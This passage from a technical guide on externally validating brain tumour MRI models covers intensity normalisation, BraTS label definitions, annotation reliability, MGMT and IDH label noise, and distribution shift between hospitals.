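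A large tumour raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the tumour look less abnormal. The last row is based on a brain that fills 16% of the file, about right for a 1.4-litre brain on the BraTS grid. In that row, healthy tissue gets nearly the same value as tumour does in the second row. Including the skull adds more variation, because its brightness differs between scans. *Lesion Segmentation in Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) uses only brain tissue for this reason.

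An alternative called WhiteStripe computes the z-score from white matter alone. Tumour size then affects the result less, provided the algorithm finds healthy white matter.

### How much these choices change the results

Most preprocessing steps matter little if training and test scans go through the same ones. Kondrateva and colleagues compared eight pipelines, all of which aligned each patient's sequences and ended by z-scoring the intensities. They used three datasets: 102 glioblastomas and 38 lower-grade gliomas from the TCGA collections, and 180 glioblastomas from a Moscow hospital. They trained two kinds of segmentation network from scratch on each version of the data and scored them by three-fold cross-validation. The results below are for nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures itself to the data.

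| Preprocessing | Dice, TCGA glioblastoma | Dice, Moscow | Dice, TCGA lower-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common voxel size | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 1 mm voxels | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Registration to SRI24 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 mm voxels and N4 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 mm voxels and skull-stripping | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A common voxel size was essential in the two larger datasets, where some voxels had 10 to 50 times the volume of others. Skull-stripping helped a little. N4 never significantly improved nnU-Net, but it raised the other network's score on the Moscow data from 0.67 to 0.72, which the researchers could not explain.

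An external tester still needs to carry out these steps, because the finished model was built for scans prepared in one particular way. Kondrateva and colleagues always trained and tested on scans prepared the same way, so they did not test a mismatch between the two.

Fiszer, Ciupek and Malawski (2025), in *Validation of Various Normalization Methods for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, measured how segmentation changes when training and test scans are normalised differently. They divided 493 UCSF-PDGM patients into six groups, normalised the scans in five groups by a different method each, left the sixth group's scans raw, and trained a model on each group. They then tested every model on all six versions of the scans from the same 17 patients. The scores below use a weighted form of Dice. Min-max scaling rescales the intensities in each scan to a fixed range.

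| Training scans | Tested on raw scans | Tested on min-max | Tested on z-score | Tested on WhiteStripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Min-max | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Z-score | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| WhiteStripe | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| All six versions together | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model trained on z-scores fell from 0.88 to 0.21 on scans of the same patients, from the same scanner, with the same reference outlines. In a published external validation, a drop like that would look like a complete failure to generalise. With only 17 test patients, small differences mean little, but this drop is far too large to be chance. Fiszer and colleagues advise testers to copy the training normalisation exactly, and to use z-scores if they can't find out what it was. The model trained on all six versions was barely affected by the differences,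 so developers can also reduce the problem by training this way.

The effect can be just as large for models that predict genetic markers. In *Impact of signal intensity normalization of MRI*, Foltyn-Dumitru, Schell and colleagues (2023) used radiomics, which measures a tumour's brightness, texture and shape with fixed formulas, to sort gliomas into three types by IDH status and 1p/19q codeletion (the loss of parts of two chromosomes). They trained the models on 492 patients from Heidelberg and tested them on 123 others from the same hospital, 160 from TCGA and 410 from UCSF. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three types.

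| Processing | Heidelberg | TCGA | UCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| N4 only | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| N4 and WhiteStripe | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| N4 and z-score | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The internal test barely revealed the problem because all the Heidelberg scans came from one manufacturer's scanners. An AUC of 0.19 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the model tended to rank patients in reverse. An external AUC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the processing before attributing the result to the patients or the model.

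Processing can also change which patients are in the test set. Foltyn-Dumitru and colleagues dropped 12 TCGA patients because normalisation failed and 41 because of poor image quality. If a model can't handle such patients in practice, its test score overstates its performance, so a report should count every exclusion.

### Mismatched label codes

BraTS stores each outline as a file of numbers, and some of the numbers have changed meaning. In 2021, label 1 was dead tissue in the tumour core, 2 was swollen or invaded tissue, and 4 was enhancing tumour, with no label 3. Since 2023, enhancing tumour has been label 3, and in the post-treatment data label 4 is the resection cavity.

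Suppose someone tests a 2021 model on post-treatment patients. A script that uses label 4 from both files compares enhancing tumour with the cavity and gives a Dice score near zero. The error is less obvious if the script counts every non-zero label, including the cavity, as whole tumour. If a patient has 40 ml of tumour and a 20 ml cavity, a model that marks the tumour perfectly scores only (2 × 40) / (40 + 60), or 0.80.

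Resampling can also corrupt labels. Ordinary interpolation averages neighbouring values, so a voxel halfway between labels 2 and 4 becomes 3, which either represents a different tissue or has no assigned meaning. Label files need nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest value. Listing the distinct values in every file before and after processing catches many of these errors.

The label codes also matter for marker prediction if the model uses the tumour outline as input. *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* blanks out everything outside the outline before making a prediction. Its external test set, MU-Glioma-Post, has a cavity label that its two training collections lack, so the image the model receives depends on whether the outline includes the cavity.

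### Missing sequences

BraTS includes only patients with all four sequences, but hospitals often have fewer. *GlioMODA* (Canisius, Buchner and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre glioma dataset in which more than 20% of sequences were missing. Excluding patients with missing sequences makes the test less like routine care. Filling the gap with zeros gives an ordinary four-sequence model an input unlike anything in its training data. BraTS Orchestrator can process an incomplete set of scans, but the model being tested may still need all four.

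One solution is to train a separate model for each set of sequences. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues at University College London did this in *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data* (2023), training nnU-Net on all 15 possible combinations of the four sequences with the 1,251 BraTS 2021 training cases. In cross-validation, Dice for the whole tumour was 0.945 with all four sequences, 0.943 with T1c and FLAIR, and 0.907 with T1 alone. Models trained without T1c still segmented enhancing tumour with a Dice of 0.76 to 0.79.

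They also tested the models on 50 glioblastoma patients from their own hospital in London, scanned on 11 machines over 15 years. Ten had recurrent tumours after surgery. The models' whole-tumour Dice scores on these patients correlated strongly with their scores on BraTS (r = 0.97), so the best combinations on BraTS were also the best in London. The London scores could still have been lower overall, because subtracting 0.1 from every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

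The evidence for the tumour's separate parts is weaker. The team judged the four-sequence model's outlines better than their own hand-drawn ones, so they checked and corrected the model's outlines and used them as the reference for the other models. That part of the test therefore mostly measures agreement between models trained on the same data.

GlioMODA is a more recent set of nnU-Net models, also trained on the 1,251 cases. Canisius and colleagues compared 11 incomplete sets of sequences with the full four on the 219 BraTS 2021 validation cases. With only T1c and FLAIR, the median Dice fell by 0.002 for both enhancing tumour and whole tumour. With FLAIR alone, it fell by 0.008 for whole tumour. With every set that lacked T1c, it fell by 0.17 to 0.20 for enhancing tumour, and with FLAIR alone the models overestimated enhancing tumour volume by a median of 2.1 ml.

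Both studies used nnU-Net and BraTS 2021 to examine segmentation without contrast, but Ruffle and colleagues call the results remarkably good, while Canisius and colleagues treat the loss as serious. A Dice of 0.79 may be enough to show roughly where a tumour enhances, but a loss of nearly 0.2 is too much for measuring whether it has grown.

With GlioMODA, an external test can include patients who have only T1c and FLAIR scans. However, GlioMODA's own evaluation was internal, using untreated patients from the BraTS release used to train it. Testers should score each set of sequences separately, because GlioMODA uses a different model for each. Radiologists also still need the pre-contrast T1 scan, because blood can be bright on T1 without any contrast agent and can be mistaken for enhancing tumour on T1c alone.

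## Checking the reference labels

A model's score also depends on the reference labels. These are hand-drawn or hand-corrected outlines for segmentation, and laboratory results for MGMT and IDH status. Both contain errors, and hospitals produce them in different ways, so a model can score lower on external data even when its predictions are no worse.

### How annotators made the BraTS 2021 outlines

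The BraTS 2021 annotators started from computer-generated tumor outlines. Baid and colleagues ran three networks that had done well in earlier challenges, DeepMedic, DeepScan and nnU-Net, and merged their outlines with the STAPLE algorithm. One volunteer neuroradiologist then corrected each merged outline by hand. Two senior neuroradiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, reviewed the result and either approved it or sent it back for more work.

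STAPLE combines the networks' outlines in a vote that gives more weight to more reliable networks. It starts with a rough estimate of the true outline and uses it to estimate each network's sensitivity (the share of tumour voxels the network marks) and specificity (the share of other voxels it leaves unmarked). It then uses these values to improve the estimated outline, and repeats the two steps until the result stops changing.

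Suppose network A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, while B and C each have 0.70 and 0.90. A marks a voxel as tumour, but B and C don't. If tumour and healthy tissue were equally likely beforehand, the odds of tumour are (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.30 / 0.90)², or about 11 to 1, so the combined label follows A.

STAPLE assumes that the networks' errors are independent. In BraTS 2021 they probably were not, because all three networks were trained on the BraTS 2020 outlines. If those outlines had a consistent bias, all three could reproduce it, and STAPLE would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

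This procedure can favour models that resemble the three networks. Annotators will fix an obvious mistake, but they have little reason to move a plausible border, even if it could equally well lie a millimetre further out. A new nnU-Net is likely to draw the border where the old one did, while an equally good model of another design may not. Small shifts lower the Dice score, especially for small tumours. If two outlines of a round tumour differ by 1 mm all the way round, their Dice score is 0.92 for a tumour 40 mm across, 0.84 for one 20 mm across and 0.68 for one 10 mm across. Measuring how much similar networks gain would require outlines drawn from scratch for the same patients.

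The post-treatment labels rely even more on a single network design. *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* describes how five nnU-Net models outlined each case and STAPLE merged the outlines before annotators corrected them. Four of the five models had been trained on scans from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), which also supplied about 600 of the roughly 2,200 cases.

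An external test can have the same problem. Calabrese and colleagues report that the UCSF-PDGM outlines were produced as part of BraTS 2021. Removing the patients who are also in BraTS leaves only patients who are new to the model, but their outlines still come from the same three networks and correction process.

### Errors that may remain in the outlines

Baid and colleagues list four common errors in automatic outlines:

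- The network labels the choroid plexus (the tissue that makes the brain's fluid) or blood that is bright on T1 as swelling.
- It labels blood vessels inside the swollen area as enhancing tumour.
- It labels such vessels as swelling.
- It labels white matter hyperintensities near the brain's fluid-filled cavities as tumour or swelling. These are bright patches on FLAIR that usually result from disease of the small blood vessels.

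Annotators were supposed to correct these errors, but a tester should still look for them in the reference outlines and in the model's output. The 2024 organisers also say that networks often miss faint enhancement and faint FLAIR changes. To make real enhancement easier to recognise, the organisers gave annotators a subtraction image (T1c minus T1).

White matter hyperintensities deserve particular attention because they are common and BraTS 2021 deliberately left them unlabelled. *GLI-AL* cites an expert review of 285 BraTS 2018 training cases, which found at least 100 mm³ of them in 68.8% of cases. *GLI-AL* also searched the 1,251 BraTS 2023 training cases for them with two automatic tools, and added lesion voxels in 857. The additions average 2.6 ml per affected case, but the tools also make mistakes.

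These patches make up only 1.8% of the total lesion volume, so they have little effect on Dice for a large tumour. But for a patient with a 10 ml tumour and 2.6 ml of patches, a model that marked the tumour perfectly and also marked the patches would have a Dice of 0.88. Lesion-wise scores can be even lower, because each separate patch may count as a false lesion.

### How closely human annotators agree

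Measuring agreement between annotators requires at least two people to outline the same scan independently. Baid and colleagues acknowledge that BraTS 2021 does not allow this, because only one annotator corrected each case and the approvers reviewed that person's work. For 2024, two separate teams annotated and approved the test cases. If both teams started from the same automatic outline, they would probably agree more than if they had worked from scratch. For the 2025 metastasis data, more than one radiologist outlined the tumours several times, according to *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation -- Metastases (BraTS-METS) 2025 Lighthouse Challenge* (2025).

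Papers often report a Dice score of 0.74 to 0.85 for agreement between human raters. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* (Pemberton, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes this range from earlier BraTS work and applies it to every region. Brak and colleagues give the range for the whole tumour only, and say that agreement is considerably lower for the non-enhancing core. They also report that one expert's repeated outlines of the same tumour vary by about 20%.

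Separate figures for each region are more useful. In *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* (Baig, Vidic and colleagues, 2024), a second neuroradiologist independently outlined 111 cases. The table shows how closely the two human outlines agreed, and how closely an nnU-Net's outline agreed with the reference outline.

| Region | Two humans, mean Dice | Two humans, median | nnU-Net, mean | nnU-Net, median |
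|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Surrounding FLAIR abnormality | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tumour core | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Dead tissue in the core | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Resection cavity | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

For the tumour core, mean agreement is far below the median because the two people agreed closely on most patients but hardly at all on a few. A report should therefore give both figures and show the worst cases.

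Other studies report different levels of agreement. *Virtual Raters for Reproducible and Objective Assessments in Radiology* reports a mean Dice of 0.825 for four people outlining the gross tumour on BraTS scans. In *ReMIND*, a collection of scans from brain tumour operations, two neurosurgical research fellows reached 0.92 on five enhancing tumours and 0.86 on five non-enhancing ones. Agreement depends on the region, the tumours and the people, so a tester should not rely on a single published range.

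### What human disagreement means for a model's score

If two experts' outlines of enhancing tumour agree at only 0.78, a model that scores 0.80 against one of them may be about as accurate as either expert. A difference of 0.01 between two models may only reflect that one draws borders more like that expert does.

Baig and colleagues conclude that their network matched or outperformed a second neuroradiologist. This is true of the scores, but the comparison favours the network because it had trained on hundreds of outlines made in the same way as the reference and could learn the annotators' habits, while the neuroradiologist worked independently. A model can therefore agree with the reference more closely than a neuroradiologist does without being better at finding tumour.

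Pemberton and colleagues call the range from 0.74 to 0.85 "clinically acceptable". That is a weak standard, because the more the experts disagree, the easier it is for a model to pass. Whether an outline is good enough depends on its use. An error that doesn't affect an estimate of tumour volume could matter a great deal in radiotherapy.

There is some evidence that average scores don't depend much on who drew the reference. For *Glioblastoma Surgery Imaging–Reporting and Data System*, eight people outlined 20 glioblastomas. The models' Dice scores against the original reference were within 1% of their scores against a majority vote of the eight, but scores for individual patients varied substantially between annotators.

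When an annotator makes the reference outlines by correcting nnU-Net output, the outlines may favor models similar to nnU-Net. A hospital can check for this by asking a second annotator to outline a sample of the test patients from scratch, without seeing the model's output or the existing outlines. The report should then give Dice scores for the model against each annotator and for the two annotators against each other. If the model agrees much better with the first annotator, its similarity to nnU-Net has probably raised its score.

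### Regions with the same name but different contents

Even a perfect outline scores badly if the model and the reference define the tumor regions differently. The table compares the BraTS 2021 definitions for untreated patients with the 2024 definitions for treated patients.

| Region | BraTS 2021, before treatment | BraTS 2024, after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing | Clear or faint enhancement | Thick or nodular enhancement, but not the thin lines that treatment leaves along cavities and the brain's lining |
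| Core without enhancement | Dead tissue | Dead tissue and cysts, but not the surgical cavity |
| Surrounding FLAIR abnormality | Swelling and invaded tissue | Swelling, invaded tissue, scarring and radiation changes |
| Resection cavity | None | A separate region |

In BraTS 2025, the surrounding region also covers changes caused by treatment, according to *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025). The "whole tumour" region in a treated patient can therefore include a lot of scarred or irradiated tissue that contains no tumour. Baig and colleagues called this region "whole lesion" in their study, which is a more accurate name.

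Dead tissue and surgical cavities can look alike. On treated patients, the nnU-Net in Baig and colleagues' study had a mean Dice of 0.38 for dead tissue, but 0.75 when they merged dead tissue and cavity into one region. A tester can make the same comparison, and a much higher merged score means that the model is finding the right area but giving it the wrong label.

The tumour core is hard to define in lower-grade gliomas, many of which don't enhance. In earlier BraTS editions, annotators divided the core into an enhancing part and a non-enhancing or dead part. The 2021 definition counts non-enhancing infiltrating tumour as part of the surrounding swelling. A 30 ml tumour with no enhancement or dead tissue could therefore be labelled entirely as core under the older definition and have no core under the 2021 one.

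Hospitals may also use the word "tumour" differently from BraTS. Pemberton and colleagues point out that surgeons and radiologists usually mean what BraTS calls the core, without the swelling. In Baig and colleagues' data, the whole tumour averages 95 ml and the core 35 ml. At those volumes, a model that outlined the whole tumour perfectly would have a Dice of 0.54 against a hospital outline of the core. Testers should read the annotation instructions and look at some outlines before calculating any scores.

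### How laboratories decide MGMT status

Methyl groups attach to DNA at CpG sites, where the base cytosine comes just before guanine. The MGMT promoter has 98 of these sites, and most tests read only a few. Baid and colleagues describe two of the tests behind the BraTS 2021 labels:

- Pyrosequencing measures the average methylation at sites 74 to 81. Above 10%, the tumour counts as methylated.
- A second test checks 17 sites individually. Baid and colleagues print the cut-off as "2% or more" methylated sites. Calabrese and colleagues, describing a 17-site test developed at UCSF, give it as two or more sites. Theirs is probably the correct version, since a single site out of 17 is already 6%.

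Because hospitals used different tests and cut-offs, the organisers released only a yes or no for each patient's methylation status. Users can't tell a tumour with 11% methylation from one with 60%, or see which test a hospital used.

Some tumours' labels depend on the cut-off. A tumour with an average methylation of 9.5% is unmethylated under the BraTS rule, but some Swedish hospitals would call it methylated because they set the cut-off at 9%. *MGMTai*, a study of a computer model that predicts methylation from DNA and RNA data, puts anything above 9% in its highest category.

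Skarin, Hallbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MGMT promoter methylation status for glioblastoma*, used survival to look for a better cut-off. They studied 451 Swedish patients who had received radiotherapy and temozolomide, and proposed three groups based on average methylation at sites 76 to 79:

| Average methylation | Patients | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 8% or less | 248 | 12.9 months |
| Between 8% and 11% | 15 | 17.6 months |
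| 11% or more | 188 | 26.6 months |

The middle group is real but small. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 8% and 11% would change at most 3% of the labels.

Switching to another test changes more. In *EpiDirect enables rapid bisulfite-free MGMT promoter methylation testing in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma* (October 2026), Németh, Selignow and colleagues ran five tests on the same 35 glioblastomas. All five gave the same result for 30 of them. The new test, EpiDirect, differed from each of the others on 6% to 11% of tumours. Four of the five disputed tumours had values near a cut-off. In the fifth, two tests missed clear methylation because the tumour lacked a piece of DNA that they needed to bind to. Németh and colleagues note that no test is generally accepted as the gold standard, so nobody can say which results are wrong.

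### Variation within a tumour and over time

A laboratory tests a small piece of tissue, while the model receives images of the whole tumour. Methylation varies among a tumour's cells, and samples usually contain some normal cells, as *Detection of O6-methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase gene methylation status in IDH-wild type glioblastomas* points out. If tumour cells with an average methylation of 15% make up only 60% of the sample, and the normal cells have none, the test measures 9%, and the tumour counts as unmethylated under the BraTS rule. Laboratories can reduce this problem by cutting away normal tissue first, as those in the Swedish study did.

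When the test scans come from treated patients, the labels may date from the first operation and be wrong by the time of the scan. *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* cites two studies of how often MGMT status changes when a tumour returns. One found a change in 38.5% of treated patients, but included only 13. The other is far more reliable because it compared 418 matched pairs of samples. It found a change in 7%, so old labels are a modest source of error.

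### Why the methylated share differs between cohorts

The share of methylated tumours varies widely between public collections. The main counts below come from Astaraki and colleagues and exclude patients with no result. The other counts for UPENN-GBM and MU-Glioma-Post, and the second count for UCSF-PDGM, come from *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH*.

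| Collection | Methylated, main count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA-MICCAI | 307 of 585 (52%) | – |
| UPENN-GBM | 140 of 317 (44%) | 80 of 232 (34%) |
| UCSF-PDGM | 302 of 416 (73%) | 255 of 412 (62%), from Calabrese and colleagues; 199 of 312 (64%) |
| LUMIERE | 37 of 80 (46%) | – |
| MU-Glioma-Post | – | 187 of 482 (39%) |

UCSF-PDGM has an unusually high share of methylated tumours, even at the 62% given in the hospital's own paper. The share was 42% in Skarin and colleagues' study, and *Defining the recommended gray zone in O6-methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase promoter methylation pyrosequencing reporting* gives 45% for glioblastoma patients in Glasgow. The gap of 18 percentage points between UCSF and UPENN-GBM is too large to be due to chance. LUMIERE is so small that its true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 57%.

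The mix of patients explains little of the gap. Astrocytomas with an IDH mutation are often methylated, according to *‘The Reports of My Death Are Greatly Exaggerated’*, and UCSF-PDGM includes more IDH-mutant tumours than UPENN-GBM. But Calabrese and colleagues also found methylation in 236 of 382 grade 4 tumours (again 62%). Only 29 grade 4 tumours had the mutation, and even if all of them were methylated, removing them would lower the share to 59%.

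The difference in tests is a more likely cause. Two methylated sites out of 17 may be easier to meet than an average of 10%, but confirming this would require running both tests on the same tumours. Selection could also contribute, since 294 of the 611 UPENN-GBM patients have no MGMT result. The share of methylated tumours in RSNA-MICCAI lies between those of UCSF and UPENN-GBM, as expected for a dataset that draws on both.

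For UCSF-PDGM, Astaraki and colleagues report 47 more methylated tumours and 43 fewer unmethylated ones than the hospital's paper. About a tenth of the labels therefore seem to differ between the two papers, and neither explains why. A tester who uses these labels should state which version of the metadata they came from and which cut-off applies.

### How label errors change the AUC

A short formula shows how much damage wrong labels can do. Let A be the AUC that the model would have with perfect labels. Let PPV be the share of positive labels that are right, and NPV the share of negative labels that are right. If the errors have nothing to do with the images, then

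observed AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1).

To see why, pick one patient labelled positive and one labelled negative:

- Both labels are right with probability PPV × NPV. The model ranks the pair correctly with probability A.
- Both are wrong with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV). The patients are really the other way round, so the model's ranking matches the labels with probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise, the two patients truly have the same status, and the ranking matches the labels half the time.

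Adding these up gives the formula. The table applies it to two models, assuming that positive and negative labels are wrong at the same rate.

| Labels that are wrong | Observed AUC if the true AUC is 0.75 | Observed AUC if the true AUC is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, which is roughly the level of disagreement between MGMT tests, an AUC of 0.75 falls to 0.70. About 40% of the labels would have to be wrong for it to fall to 0.55. Faulty test labels are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why some MGMT models score close to 0.55 on new patients. This calculation doesn't cover errors in the training labels, which can lower the AUC by making the model itself worse.

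The formula can be inaccurate if the label errors are related to the images. Tumours near the cut-off are the most likely to be mislabelled. If they also look intermediate on a scan, the model would rank them unreliably even if the labels were correct, so the errors reduce measured performance less than the formula predicts.

Differences between hospitals can even raise the AUC. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one with 62% methylated tumours and the other with 44%. A model that used the scans only to identify the hospital would have an AUC of 0.59. If the 62% were replaced by the higher UCSF count of 73%, the AUC would be 0.65. Testers can avoid this by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

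### IDH labels and the 2021 classification

IDH status is a more reliable label than MGMT status because sequencing tests for a specific DNA change, with no need to choose a percentage cutoff. Calabrese and colleagues report that UCSF sequenced every tumour in its collection. IDH labels can be wrong when researchers infer the mutation from the diagnosis or mishandle missing results.

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) redefined glioblastoma to exclude tumours with an IDH mutation. A grade 4 tumour with the mutation, formerly called an IDH-mutant glioblastoma, is now an astrocytoma. Some tumours without the mutation that look low-grade under a microscope now count as glioblastomas because of other genetic changes.

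Diagnoses in older cohorts follow older classifications. The hospital patients in Pemberton and colleagues' study were scanned in 2012 and 2013 and diagnosed under the 2007 classification, which relied on the tumour's appearance under a microscope. In such a cohort, a "low-grade" tumour may lack an IDH mutation and a "glioblastoma" may have one. Applying the 2021 definition of glioblastoma strictly to UPENN-GBM would remove its 16 IDH-mutant patients and leave no positive cases to test on.

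In UCSF-PDGM, grade is a poor substitute for sequencing. Of the 98 grade 2 and 3 tumours with a result, 23 lack the mutation, while 29 of the 402 grade 4 tumours have it. If a tester labelled all lower-grade tumours as mutant and all grade 4 tumours as not mutant, the labels would have a PPV of 0.77 and an NPV of 0.93. By the formula, a model with a true AUC of 0.95 would then score about 0.81. This is a rough guide, because a model that had learned to recognise grade instead of the mutation would score higher against these labels than against sequencing.

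### Unknown IDH results counted as mutations

Unknown results can do more harm to the labels than the change in classification. Astaraki and colleagues list 16 IDH-mutant and 499 non-mutant tumours in UPENN-GBM, plus 96 marked NOS/NEC. Doctors use NOS ("not otherwise specified") when test results are missing or incomplete, and NEC ("not elsewhere classified") when the results fit no standard diagnosis. Neither term means that the tumour has an IDH mutation.

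At least one study seems to have counted the 96 tumours as mutant. *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* gives 112 mutant tumours in UPENN-GBM, which is exactly the 16 mutant tumours plus these 96. Astaraki and colleagues may have done the same. They trained their model to separate non-mutant tumours from "the rest", and their total of 1,180 patients with IDH labels is correct only if it includes the 96.

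If the unknown tumours have the mutation as rarely as the tested ones, only about 19 of the 112 are truly mutant. By the formula, even a perfect model would then have an AUC of 0.58 on UPENN-GBM.

The first of these studies combined UPENN-GBM with UCSF-PDGM and reported an AUC of 0.94 on 30 internal test patients. If the unknown cases were spread evenly through the data and looked like other non-mutant tumours, a perfect model could reach an AUC of only about 0.78. The test set may have included few of the unknown cases, or the model may have learned to recognise them by something other than the mutation, such as a difference in how their scans or outlines were made.

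Testers should exclude patients whose IDH status is unknown, then compare the ages and tumour grades of excluded and included patients. If doctors mostly skipped IDH testing in older people, who seldom have the mutation, the included patients will be younger and more often IDH-mutant than those the hospital normally treats.

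## Finding how the new data differ and correcting for it

A model can do worse at a new hospital even when none of the test patients were in its training data, the scans are in the right format and the labels are sound. The remaining causes are differences in the patients, in how hospitals scan them and in what the labels mean. Corrections exist for some of these differences, but correcting for one kind can make another worse, so a tester should first find out which kind is present.

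### Kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a patient's images and y the label, which is an outline in segmentation and a marker status in MGMT or IDH prediction. Training and test data can differ in three ways:

- The mix of images, p(x), changes. For example, a hospital with 1.5 tesla (T) scanners usually produces noisier images than one with 3 T scanners.
- The mix of labels, p(y), changes. IDH mutations are about ten times as common in the Erasmus patients (33%) as in UPENN-GBM (3.1%).
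- The label that goes with a given image, p(y given x), changes. Two hospitals with different MGMT cut-offs can label the same tumour differently.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify shifts by their cause. The table applies their scheme to gliomas.

| Shift | What differs | Glioma example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the scanner turns anatomy into an image | Field strength, manufacturer, slice thickness; a lower dose of contrast agent, which brightens the tumour less |
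| Population | The patients' anatomy | Older patients, whose brains have shrunk |
| Prevalence | The share of each label | A hospital that sees mostly grade 4 tumours, few of them IDH-mutant |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the anatomy | Treated tumours, with cavities and scarring |
| Annotation | How people assign labels | Counting non-enhancing tumour as core or as surrounding swelling |

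Scans from a new country can differ in several ways at once. *SmaRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes scans from sub-Saharan Africa as having lower resolution and more motion, in patients who often reach hospital late in the disease.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) but not in p(y given x). A good model should then need no correction, provided its training data included similar images. Scanner changes fit this definition only roughly because, before normalisation, the same FLAIR value may indicate swelling on one scanner and healthy tissue on another.

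In a pure prevalence shift, each type of tumour looks the same as before, but the model's probabilities are wrong. Let π₀ be the share of positive patients in the training data and π₁ the share at the new hospital. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a model trained on the Erasmus patients gives someone a 66% chance of an IDH mutation, the right figure for an identical scan in UPENN-GBM is about 11%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so their ranking and the AUC don't change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that accuracy and the best cut-off for a yes-or-no answer do change.

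No such formula exists for a change in labelling rules or in how tumours look after treatment. Castro and colleagues say that different labelling rules may require people to relabel some of the data.

Dataset curation also causes shifts. Removing poor-quality scans has much the same effect as changing the scanner. Selecting patients by both image and diagnosis can create associations that don't exist among patients in general.

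### When the source reveals the diagnosis

Public glioma collections contain such different mixes of tumours that the source of a scan can give away its label. *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* (2025) combines 1,427 patients from six collections:

| Collection | Patients used | IDH-mutant |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA-LGG | 84 | 100% |
| Erasmus | 389 | 35% |
| UCSF-PDGM | 443 | 17% |
| IvyGAP | 31 | 3% |
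| TCGA-GBM | 106 | 0% |
| UPENN-GBM | 374 | 0% |

Suppose a model could recognise only which collection a patient came from, and used the share of mutant tumours in that collection as the patient's probability of a mutation. Its AUC on the combined patients would be 0.85, although it used no information about the tumour. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut, and a network trained on the combined data could easily learn it. This study avoided the problem by using a language model that it did not train on these patients, and by scoring each collection separately.

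A scan's source can be identified from very little information. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain scans from a multi-site autism project to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and could still predict the site with a score of 0.95. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis made almost no difference. Putting all scans on the same grid therefore does not remove the information that identifies their site.

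A shortcut usually stops working at a new hospital, and the model's score falls. But it can keep working if the external test combines collections with the same imbalance as the training data, for example with IDH-mutant patients from TCGA-LGG and the rest from TCGA-GBM. As with MGMT prediction, the remedy is to calculate a separate AUC for each collection, which requires enough patients with each label. In the table, only UCSF-PDGM and Erasmus have enough.

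According to *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, all 1,800 tumour-free images in a popular Kaggle dataset of brain tumour images come from a single source collection. A model could therefore pick them out by image style alone.

### Checks before the main test

The first check is to compare scanner settings. *Advancing The Cancer Genome Atlas glioma MRI collections with expert segmentation labels* lists useful header fields, including manufacturer, model, field strength, slice thickness, and the timing settings that determine contrast between tissues.

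The next table shows how much these settings vary. The first two rows come from *Machine Learning Based on a Multiparametric and Multiregional Radiomics Signature*, which used glioblastoma scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive and one hospital. The other rows come from *The LUMIERE dataset* and from *Automatic Histogram Specification for Glioma Grading Using Multicenter Data*, which used scans from a hospital in Henan, China.

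| Scans | Field strength | T1c slice thickness | FLAIR slice thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive glioblastomas | 1.5 or 3 T | 1–5 mm | 2.5–5 mm |
| Single hospital | 3 T | 1–5 mm | 5 mm |
| LUMIERE | 1.9 T on average | 1.25 mm on average | 3.7 mm on average |
| Henan | 1.5 or 3 T | 5–6.5 mm | – |

The comparison has to use the original files because resampling would give all of these scans 1 mm voxels. It can also reveal gaps in a test set. For example, 95% of the scans in LUMIERE come from Siemens machines, so testing on it provides little evidence of how a model performs on scans from other makes.

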